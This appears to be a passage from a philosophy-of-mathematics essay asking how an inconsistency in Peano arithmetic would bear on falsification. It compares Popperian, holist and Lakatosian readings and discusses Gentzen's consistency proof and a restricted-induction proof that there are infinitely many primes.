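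Observation and proof are closer here than anywhere else in mathematics, but the marks matter only because they express an argument. Chow notes that a symbol is not identical to any particular collection of chalk particles, since people can write the same symbol in ink or display it on a screen. If the only copy of the derivation had a smudge in line 40, the refutation would be just as good, provided a reader could work out what belonged there.

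An inconsistent theory contradicts every basic statement, so by Popper's definition a report of either a white swan or a black one would falsify an inconsistent arithmetic. Popper saw this and required empirical theories to be consistent as well as falsifiable. A theory that conflicts with every possible report gives us no basis for expecting one report rather than another, and finding its inconsistency requires no observation.

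A holist would see less of a difference. Until the derivation appeared, people had treated the success of physics as support for the mathematics in it, and now they would have to revise the whole. They could restrict induction or weaken the logic, choosing whatever disturbed their other beliefs least. This describes well what would happen, but the derivation would make a revision necessary even if every physical prediction had come true, and most predictions that relied on arithmetic presumably had. The holist would also have to explain how so much successful science could have confirmed an inconsistent theory. The natural answer is that it confirmed only the part scientists used, but this gives up the idea that evidence supports a theory only as a whole.

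A follower of Lakatos would call the derivation a logical falsifier, like Russell's paradox. Lakatos also relied on Gödel to argue that a system's axioms remain conjectures, however long they have survived, if nobody can prove the system consistent without assuming something at least as open to doubt. Gentzen's proof weakens this argument for Peano arithmetic, because many people find the assumption about purses easier to accept than induction for every property the language can express. There is no comparable proof for ZF.

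The Popperian and the follower of Lakatos agree about what happened and differ mainly in emphasis. The Popperian stresses that the refutation was not empirical, while the follower of Lakatos stresses that it was a refutation. The Popperian's description fits the question about theorems better, because every theorem would still follow from the Peano axioms, although people would lose their reason to think that the axioms are true.

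Chow expects that mathematicians would analyse the contradiction and move to a system that avoids it. They already know a great deal about which axioms each theorem needs. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies primes together, and in a system with induction as restricted as Nelson wanted, there may be no number as large as the product. But in 1988 Jeff Paris, Alex Wilkie and Alan Woods found a different proof that works with restricted induction and much smaller numbers. Unless the contradiction could also be derived from the weaker axioms used in that proof, there would still be infinitely many primes.
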